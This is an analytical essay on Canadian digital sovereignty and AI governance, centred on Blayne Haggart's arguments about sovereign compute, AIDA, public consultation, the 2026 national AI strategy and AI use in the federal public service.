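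In November 2026 Ottawa defined a sovereign compute provider, meaning a supplier of computing power for AI. The company must be incorporated in Canada, have "ultimate Canadian ownership and decision-making authority", run its computers in Canada, and process and store data there. The federal AI Compute Access Fund pays up to 80 percent of a customer's eligible costs with a sovereign provider, but at most 50 percent with a foreign company's Canadian subsidiary.

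Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, thinks the definition helps most with reducing reliance on foreign vendors and least with protecting data. In *The Three Branches of Digital Sovereignty*, Geist (2026) points out that a US court applying the CLOUD Act asks whether a company has enough links to the United States and whether it controls the records, regardless of who owns it. A Canadian-owned provider with American operations can therefore receive the same order as Microsoft. The federal Treasury Board reached a similar conclusion in its own framework, under which the government has full legal control only if it runs the service itself or the provider operates entirely under Canadian jurisdiction.

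The definition also falls short by Haggart's test, because Haggart's warning about political pressure covers companies that operate in the United States as well as those based there. Yet a stricter rule would exclude any Canadian firm that had succeeded in the American market. Ottawa has accepted some legal exposure in choosing a definition that helps build a domestic industry.

### Why states, and which states

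Moving control from a company to a government is an improvement only if people have more say over the government than over the company. Haggart argues that they do. He starts from the view that someone always sets the rules for platforms, the online services where users interact. In practice, this is either a state or a company. Users cannot make the rules themselves, but they can influence companies as customers and states as voters, and only voters can remove the people in charge.

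Haggart developed the argument in *Global platform governance and the internet-governance impossibility theorem* (2019), a conference paper that became a journal article in 2020. The paper adapts a claim by the economist Dani Rodrik about the world economy. In Haggart's version, no arrangement can fully achieve democracy, national sovereignty and global platform governance at the same time.

Suppose one democracy votes to ban Holocaust denial online and another votes to allow it. A single global rule would have to override one of those votes. If the platform imposes its own rule, the countries keep their governments, but their voters have no say in the rule. If a world electorate decides, the rule is democratic, but the two countries no longer govern themselves, and no such electorate exists. If each country keeps its own rule, there is no longer a single global regime. Haggart chooses the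 last option and would add international "traffic rules" to manage the points where national systems meet.

Haggart used this scheme to judge four proposals. Facebook's Oversight Board, a panel of outside experts who hear appeals against the company's decisions on posts, keeps global rules and leaves Facebook in charge of them. David Kaye, then the United Nations' special rapporteur on free expression, wanted platforms to follow international human rights law. Haggart found this muddled, since the companies would still interpret the law. In its 2019 Online Harms White Paper, the British government chose democracy and sovereignty by proposing to put a regulator answerable to Parliament in charge. Haggart's favourite was the proposal that the French president, Emmanuel Macron, sketched in a 2018 speech for an agreement on basic democratic standards that would leave room for national differences.

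"Theorem" is a strong word for this, because the result depends on the premise that people in different countries will not accept common lawmakers. That premise is a political judgment, and it may be truer of the world as a whole than of a single region. The European Union has an elected parliament and common rules for platforms across 27 countries, each of which gave up some sovereignty to get them. This is compatible with Haggart's claim that nobody gets all three goals in full, but it shows that countries can give up part of one goal to get more of another.

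In *Democratic legitimacy in global platform governance* (Telecommunications Policy, 2021), Haggart and the legal scholar Clara Iglesias Keller proposed a more detailed test of democratic legitimacy, borrowed from research on the European Union. Input legitimacy depends on whether the people affected can help make the rules and change them. Throughput legitimacy concerns the process, including whether it is open and accountable. Output legitimacy depends on whether the results work and fit the community's values. A bad process can discredit good results, but a good one does little to legitimize a system in which nobody had a vote.

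In a conference version of the paper, Haggart and Iglesias Keller found that the Oversight Board did best on process, with published rules and reasoned decisions. It did badly on input, as Facebook consulted 650 people in workshops and 1,206 through an online questionnaire when it had about 2.5 billion users. They had doubts about output because the board could hear only a tiny fraction of disputes and had up to 90 days to decide each.

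Haggart and Iglesias Keller also examined the Manila Principles, civil-society groups' proposals under which platforms would have to remove material only if a court ordered it. Courts have a better claim to input legitimacy because elected legislatures create them and can change the law they apply. But judges rule on one dispute at a time. In Brazil, a television personality sued over an unauthorized video on YouTube, and when copies kept reappearing, the judge had internet providers block the whole site nationwide for 48 hours. Haggart and Iglesias Keller concluded that courts can protect individual rights but cannot govern platforms alone. More generally, they found that schemes not grounded in a democratic state, including those based on human rights, tend to overemphasize process.

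### The Online News Act

Canada has tried state-led regulation of this kind. The Online News Act, passed in June 2023, required the largest platforms to negotiate payments to Canadian news organizations for making their work available, with arbitration if talks failed. Meta removed news from Facebook and Instagram in Canada that summer so the law would not apply to it. Google kept carrying news and agreed to pay C$100 million a year, adjusted for inflation, in return for an exemption from bargaining.

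Haggart sees the block as a lesson about dependence. Companies with monopoly powers can decide to stop providing a service, Haggart told Hasan, "and that hurts Canada." In Haggart's view, Canada should have treated such services as essential infrastructure much earlier. Geist opposed the law itself, arguing that it made platforms pay for links, which send readers to news sites. Before it passed, Geist warned that Meta might leave and publishers would be worse off.

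The Act does well on the input part of Haggart and Iglesias Keller's test because an elected Parliament passed it. Its results are mixed, since Google's money reaches newsrooms but publishers lost their audience on Meta's services and got nothing from Meta. The block was still in place in early 2026, when Hasan reported that Meta remained in talks with Canada about restoring news. The Act shows that a state can set terms for a platform without being able to make it keep carrying news. Geist was right about the immediate effect. Haggart's point also holds, because a company that can remove news from the country's main social networks has a power that Parliament did not give it and could not easily take away.

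### When the state does the watching

Governments also spy on people and censor them, which is the usual reason for wanting to keep states away from the internet. Haggart judges a restriction by whether it came from a democratic process, so he holds that Canada may limit speech in ways that a dictatorship may not. He rejects the idea that the choice is between a free global network and a Chinese one. The headline advice in Brock University's *Brock expert available to comment on role of states in internet governance* (2021) was "Don't fear the splinternet", meaning an internet that breaks up as states take a larger role.

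Elections alone are a weak safeguard, though. An elected government carried out the surveillance that Snowden exposed, which Haggart cites as an abuse. Haggart has also written that informal influence by a regulator need not be undemocratic, giving the example of Canadian central bankers who use "moral suasion" on the big banks. This method is hard to distinguish from shadow regulation, so the difference has to be whether the people affected know about the pressure and can vote against those who apply it. Canadians who hear that Ottawa has pressured a Canadian bank can vote against the government, but they have no vote when Washington pressures Microsoft.

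Bill C-22, which Ottawa was promoting in the summer of 2026, complicates this distinction. In the webinar Lowey covered, Josh Tabish of the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, said the bill threatened to weaken encryption and would build surveillance capabilities into the networks of cloud and AI providers. Parliament can debate the bill openly and voters can punish its sponsors, so it has more democratic legitimacy than secret surveillance. But if Tabish is right, it would weaken the encryption that lets Canadians keep their data private on an American cloud, and Canadian providers would have to comply too.

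## Canadian AI law and industrial policy

Haggart wants elected governments to set the rules for AI, so his argument depends on how well they do it. Canada's first attempt at a general AI law, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), failed. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the federal department that also promotes the AI industry, drafted the bill. Haggart objected to how ISED prepared it, and later to how the government consulted the public on its AI strategy.

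### The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act

The government introduced AIDA in June 2022 as the third part of Bill C-27, which also contained a new privacy law. AIDA covered companies that developed, sold or ran AI systems across provincial or national borders. It excluded federal departments, as well as technology controlled by the military and intelligence agencies.

Most of the bill's duties applied to "high-impact" systems. A company would have had to decide whether its system was high-impact and, if so, reduce the risk of harm and discrimination, monitor whether its precautions worked, and publish a plain-language description. It would also have had to tell the minister if the system caused serious harm or was likely to. The bill left the definition of "high-impact" to later regulations, as the law firm Blakes pointed out. In November 2023 the minister, François-Philippe Champagne,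 proposed amendments that listed seven kinds of high-impact use, including hiring, health care and policing.

The minister would have enforced the act with the help of an AI and Data Commissioner inside the same department. The minister could have ordered a company to stop using a high-impact system that posed a serious risk of imminent harm. For the worst offences, a court could have fined a company C$25 million or 5 percent of its worldwide revenue, whichever was greater. The bill went to a Commons committee in April 2023 and was still there when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025, according to openparliament.ca's *Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2022* (2022).

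### One department as promoter and regulator

Haggart criticized AIDA mainly through the *Joint letter of concern regarding the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA)* (2023), which he signed in September 2023 along with Tusikov, Michael Geist, Teresa Scassa and many others. The signatories wanted the government to remove AIDA from Bill C-27 and rework it. They thought ISED should not be the sole regulator of an industry it had a mandate to develop. They quoted advice from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development that giving one regulator both jobs can make it less effective and reduce public confidence in it. Jim Balsillie, whose Centre for Digital Rights also signed, made the same objection before a Commons committee.

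The objection follows from Haggart and Tusikov's theory that states and leading technology firms form a working alliance. A department that wants the industry to grow has a reason to define "high-impact" narrowly. A precedent is the US Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split it up in 1974, after years of complaints that it neglected safety.

Critics also pointed to the budget. The government set aside C$5.1 million for the new commissioner and C$2 billion to stimulate the AI industry, according to ICLMG's *Key stakeholders call for withdrawal of controversial AI legislation*, a 2024 release from a coalition of civil liberties groups. That comparison is loose, because computing infrastructure costs more than regulatory staff whatever a government's priorities. The commissioner would also have received about an eighth of what the federal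 privacy commissioner gets, which is more telling. None of this proves that ISED would have regulated badly, and its knowledge of the industry might have helped it write workable rules. But AIDA left so much to later regulations that Canadians would have had to rely heavily on the department's judgment.

Opposition to the bill had broadened by April 2024, when Haggart and Tusikov signed the *Joint call for AIDA to be sent back for meaningful public consultation* (2024) alongside Amnesty International, a marketing association and the Macdonald-Laurier Institute, a conservative think tank. The signatories noted that the Assembly of First Nations and the Canadian Chamber of Commerce had both asked for more consultation. They said their objections to the bill's content varied but they all thought it lacked democratic legitimacy. Haggart's signature is therefore good evidence of his view of the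 process but weaker evidence of his view on any particular clause.

The main argument for passing the bill anyway was that a flawed law could be improved later. Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal computer scientist and pioneer of modern AI, urged the committee in early 2024 to put a law in place quickly, even an imperfect one. This argument is stronger now because the bill lapsed and the next government did not revive it. In 2023 the signatories thought that Ottawa could rework AIDA and still have rules in effect in 2025. The critics underestimated the risk of waiting, though they did not cause the election or the change of prime minister.

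In *How AI regulation can drive Canada's economic future*, the legal scholar and economist Gillian Hadfield (2025) suggested "regulatory markets" as a different way to organize oversight. The government would set the results it wants and license private regulators, which would compete to get companies to achieve them. This would take daily supervision away from ISED and might create a new Canadian industry. It would also hand public rules to private firms that depend on the regulated companies for business, a conflict of interest that Haggart would probably not accept.

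### Brazil's internet bill of rights

Haggart's views on consultation predate AIDA. While ISED was asking Canadians about "digital and data transformation", Tusikov and Haggart (2018) proposed in *Implementing a National Data Strategy* that Canada follow the method Brazil had used for its internet bill of rights, the Marco Civil da Internet. The Marco Civil sets out principles on privacy, free expression and net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike.

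It grew out of protests in 2007 against a cybercrime bill with severe penalties for copyright violations such as copying music from CDs. Ronaldo Lemos, a lawyer and activist, argued in a newspaper that Brazil needed a law based on civil rights instead of criminal penalties, and President Lula endorsed the idea in 2009. The Ministry of Justice then invited a group of experts to choose the main topics and explain them to the public.

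The consultation had two rounds, between October 2009 and May 2010. In the first, anyone could comment on the topics online, suggest others, and read what everyone else had written. The experts and ministry staff used the comments to write a draft bill. In the second round, people could support each article or propose different wording. The ministry also said it would post any comments it received privately, so companies could not make their case to officials out of public view.

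In April and May 2018, Tusikov and Haggart interviewed academics, officials, industry representatives and activists who had helped run the consultation or draft the law. All of them said the Brazilian public saw the law as highly legitimate, and they partly credited the open process. Some thought the law had changed little. The open process did not stop lobbying, and copyright holders got copyright removed from the bill in return for supporting net neutrality. The bill passed only in April 2014, helped by Edward Snowden's revelation that the United States had spied on President Dilma Rousseff.

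These interviewees could describe the process well, but they had a stake in its reputation and could not speak for the Brazilian public. The process's legitimacy also did not settle the law permanently, since Brazil's Supreme Court found in June 2025 that the law's main rule on platforms' liability for users' posts was partly unconstitutional.

The Brazilian case shows that a serious consultation need not take too long. The two rounds took about eight months in total, and most of the delay came afterwards in Congress. ISED introduced AIDA without first consulting the public, and two and a half years later it still had not become law.

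Tusikov and Haggart recommended that non-partisan experts design any Canadian consultation, that industry take part without setting the agenda, and that Parliament make the final decision. They also wanted to start from human rights instead of treating data as an economic resource. This is consistent with Haggart's criticism of schemes that let platforms interpret human rights law for themselves, because Parliament would write the rules.

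In August 2023, news emerged that Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada was holding a short, invitation-only consultation on a voluntary code for generative AI. In *The Canadian government's poor track record on public consultations*, published in The Conversation, Haggart and Tusikov objected that the department had chosen voluntary regulation before asking the public what the problem was. They added that an unpublicized consultation in the middle of summer would attract hardly anyone except well-funded industry groups.

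### The thirty-day sprint

Evan Solomon became Canada's first AI minister in 2025. In his first speech as minister, Solomon said Canada would stop "over-indexing on warnings and regulation" and focus its rules on privacy and data protection, according to FIPA's *New AI minister says Canada won’t over-index on AI regulation*. That October, Solomon gave a 28-person task force and the public 30 days to contribute to a new national AI strategy, in what the government called a "national sprint".

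Haggart and Tusikov replied in Policy Options that no thirty-day sprint could produce sound ideas in the public interest. They also thought the government was asking the wrong question because it was treating its quarrel with Washington as a temporary trade dispute. In their view, the United States was becoming authoritarian and Canada needed to plan for that. They accused Ottawa of neglecting its role as a regulator in its haste to spread AI.

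They also joined 41 organizations and more than 120 individuals in signing *Civil Society and Human Rights Groups Reject “National Sprint” on AI Strategy* (2025). The signatories said the task force lacked human rights and civil liberties representatives, and the survey used leading questions and put business first. They asked the government to change both and extend the deadline to February 2, 2026. In the meantime, they refused to take part and announced their own People's Consultation on AI. According to ICLMG's *Civil Society Launches People’s Consultation on AI*, the government then used AI to assess the public's responses.

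The process differed from Brazil's at almost every step, although a strategy is not binding and any bill that follows must still pass through Parliament. The strategy does, however, influence which bills the government writes. The boycott also had a drawback, since it left fewer critics in the official record, and an article listed in Policy Options that December called it "counterproductive". The critics were right about the deadline, because the government did not publish its strategy until June 2026, four months after the date they had asked for, and so could have given people the extra time.

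### Cohere and the return on public money

Haggart also questions what Canada gets for the money it spends on technology. In the 2018 brief, Tusikov and Haggart cited Haggart's essay on the government's role in the data-driven economy to make the point that policies designed for manufacturing, such as free trade, can damage an economy based on data and IP. The dispute over Sidewalk Labs raised the same worry, which also applies to AI because a foreign company can use Canadian research or computers and keep the resulting IP and data elsewhere.

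Haggart and Tusikov's example in 2025 was Cohere, a Toronto company that develops language models. They described a C$240 million deal, signed that summer, to improve public service operations. Their description combines two agreements. In December 2024, Ottawa committed up to C$240 million to help Cohere buy computing power. In August 2025, it signed a separate memorandum of understanding with the company to look for uses of AI in government. The C$240 million is therefore a subsidy to an AI developer and does not show how much Ottawa is spending to automate its own work.

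It is still unclear who benefits from the subsidy. Cohere planned to train its models at a new data centre in Cambridge, Ontario, run by CoreWeave, an American cloud company subject to the CLOUD Act. Haggart and Tusikov doubted that this would make Canada's data more independent. They quoted Jim Hinton, an IP expert: "Simply buying compute capacity doesn't make Canada richer".

Under their own theory of rents, the deal looks somewhat better, because a Canadian company would own the models and the American company would own only chips that soon go out of date. The larger risk is that a foreign buyer later acquires Cohere and its models. Conditions on the sale of the company or its IP would therefore protect the public's investment better than a rule about who runs the data centre, though that rule would do more for security.

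Haggart and Tusikov argue that Cohere has a conflict of interest in advising the government on where to use AI under the memorandum, because it sells AI. This objection is strong if officials cannot independently judge the company's suggestions. It is a reason to keep technical experts in the public service, as Haggart and Tusikov want.

### AI in the public service

Prime Minister Mark Carney's government plans to cut 28,000 public service jobs by 2029 and to use AI to make the remaining workforce more productive. In April 2026 Haggart and Tusikov argued in Policy Options that using AI to cut costs would put lives at risk. They began with Phoenix, a payroll system that was supposed to save the federal government C$70 million a year. Trying to fix it has instead cost C$4.34 billion.

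One of their cases clearly involves generative AI. The immigration department rejected an application for permanent residence because the applicant's job duties did not match her claimed work experience, but an AI tool had made up the duties. The department says it uses such tools only to summarize and produce documents, which it rates as low risk, and not to reject applications or recommend rejection. Haggart and Tusikov answer that this distinction matters little if an official then decides on the basis of a false summary, as happened here.

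The deadliest cases involve other technology. Canada's food inspectors relied on an algorithm and bad data to choose which plants to visit, and Haggart and Tusikov link this to three deaths from listeria in 2024. In Quebec, a new welfare system uses algorithms to help decide who is eligible, and splits each file among officials in different regions. A man killed himself after staff wrongly told him he did not qualify. Australia's "robodebt" program wrongly identified 450,000 people as welfare cheats, and Haggart and Tusikov link it to at least three suicides. Robodebt worked largely by averaging people's annual income across the year, a simple calculation that a much older computer could have done.

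These cases are therefore good evidence for Haggart and Tusikov's wider point about organizations, though poor evidence about the reliability of language models. Governments often promise to keep a "human in the loop" to review what the machine produces. Haggart and Tusikov argue that this protects people only if the reviewer has the time, knowledge and authority to disagree. People already tend to defer to computers, and staff cuts give them less time to check. Over the years they may also lose the skills to notice a mistake. Proper review costs money, so a government can't count on AI for both large savings and careful decisions.

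But the existing service may be bad too. The Tyee (2026) reports that the auditor general found the government's tax chatbot gave incorrect information 66 percent of the time. The same audit found that call-centre staff answered general questions about individual taxes correctly only 17 percent of the time. This doesn't justify keeping a bad chatbot, but a fair test of a new system should compare it with the service people actually receive, and count how many wrong answers someone catches before they do harm.

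### "AI for All" and the bills of 2026

Carney launched the new strategy, "AI for All", on June 4, 2026. The government aims for C$200 billion in economic growth and 250,000 AI-related jobs over five years, according to Santis Health's *National AI Strategy* (2026). It also wants the share of businesses using AI to rise from 12 to 60 percent by 2034, Immigration2Canada (2026) reports. Ottawa will act as an "anchor customer" for Canadian AI companies under its Buy Canadian policy, according to DLA Piper's *Canada unveils national AI strategy* (2026).

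The argument for faster adoption is that a country can benefit greatly from technology it does not own. In *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, the minister describes Robert Chen, a children's heart specialist in Halifax who built an application to diagnose heart murmurs in newborns, which could shorten parents' wait by months. If Chen had bought the application from an American company, families would still have gained that time, and only the fee would have left the country. Haggart and Tusikov's focus on who collects rents tends to leave out this kind of benefit. Adoption targets have the opposite weakness, because they count a useless chatbot the same as a good diagnostic tool.

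Buying from Canadian companies partly fits Haggart's position on dependence, but it is still what he and Tusikov call digital economic nationalism. It also adds to the conflict they saw in AIDA, because the government would now be promoting, buying from and regulating the same companies.

The strategy relies heavily on voluntary measures. Ignacio Cofone (Policy Options, 2026) points out that its Trusted AI certificate helps customers choose between products but imposes no requirements on companies. The government will also fund an AI Safety Institute to evaluate models and publish the results, but the institute will have no power to block their release. AIDA, which Haggart and the other signatories considered inadequate, would have let the minister halt some dangerous systems, so the strategy offers Canadians less protection on this point.

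The government calls trust the "North Star" of the strategy. However, in a 2025 survey, only 34 percent of Canadians were willing to trust AI and 75 percent expected the government to regulate it, according to Unpublished's *Canada Finally Has a National AI Strategy. Experts Hate It* (2026). Haggart and Tusikov wrote about regulation again on July 30 in "Canada can't regulate Big Tech by trusting Big Tech", an article listed in Policy Options' *Science and Technology* section.

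The government chose narrower laws instead of a general AI act. On June 10 it introduced Bill C-34, which would create a Digital Safety Commission and regulate social media and some chatbots. The chatbot rules would cover behaviour over long interactions with a user as well as individual statements (Mehta, 2026, *Who controls the chatbot?*). The regulator could fine companies up to C$10 million (Patriquin and Osman, 2026, *Big Tech says it will work with Ottawa on plan*). The government also proposed a ban on social media for children under 16 and a privacy bill that, as Geist (2026) notes, would take the regulation of private companies away from the federal privacy commissioner.

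Narrow laws let Parliament debate a specific harm, such as a chatbot that encourages a teenager's suicidal thoughts, without first agreeing on a definition of "high-impact" AI. A separate commission also partly addresses the objection to ISED's double role. But Bill C-34 targets online services, whereas Champagne's amendments to AIDA would also have covered software that screens job applicants or helps decide on medical care. Human rights and privacy laws still apply to those uses, but they mostly help people who already know or suspect that a system has wronged them. AIDA would have required companies to look for such risks in advance, and the government has not committed to legislating that duty for any type of high-risk system.
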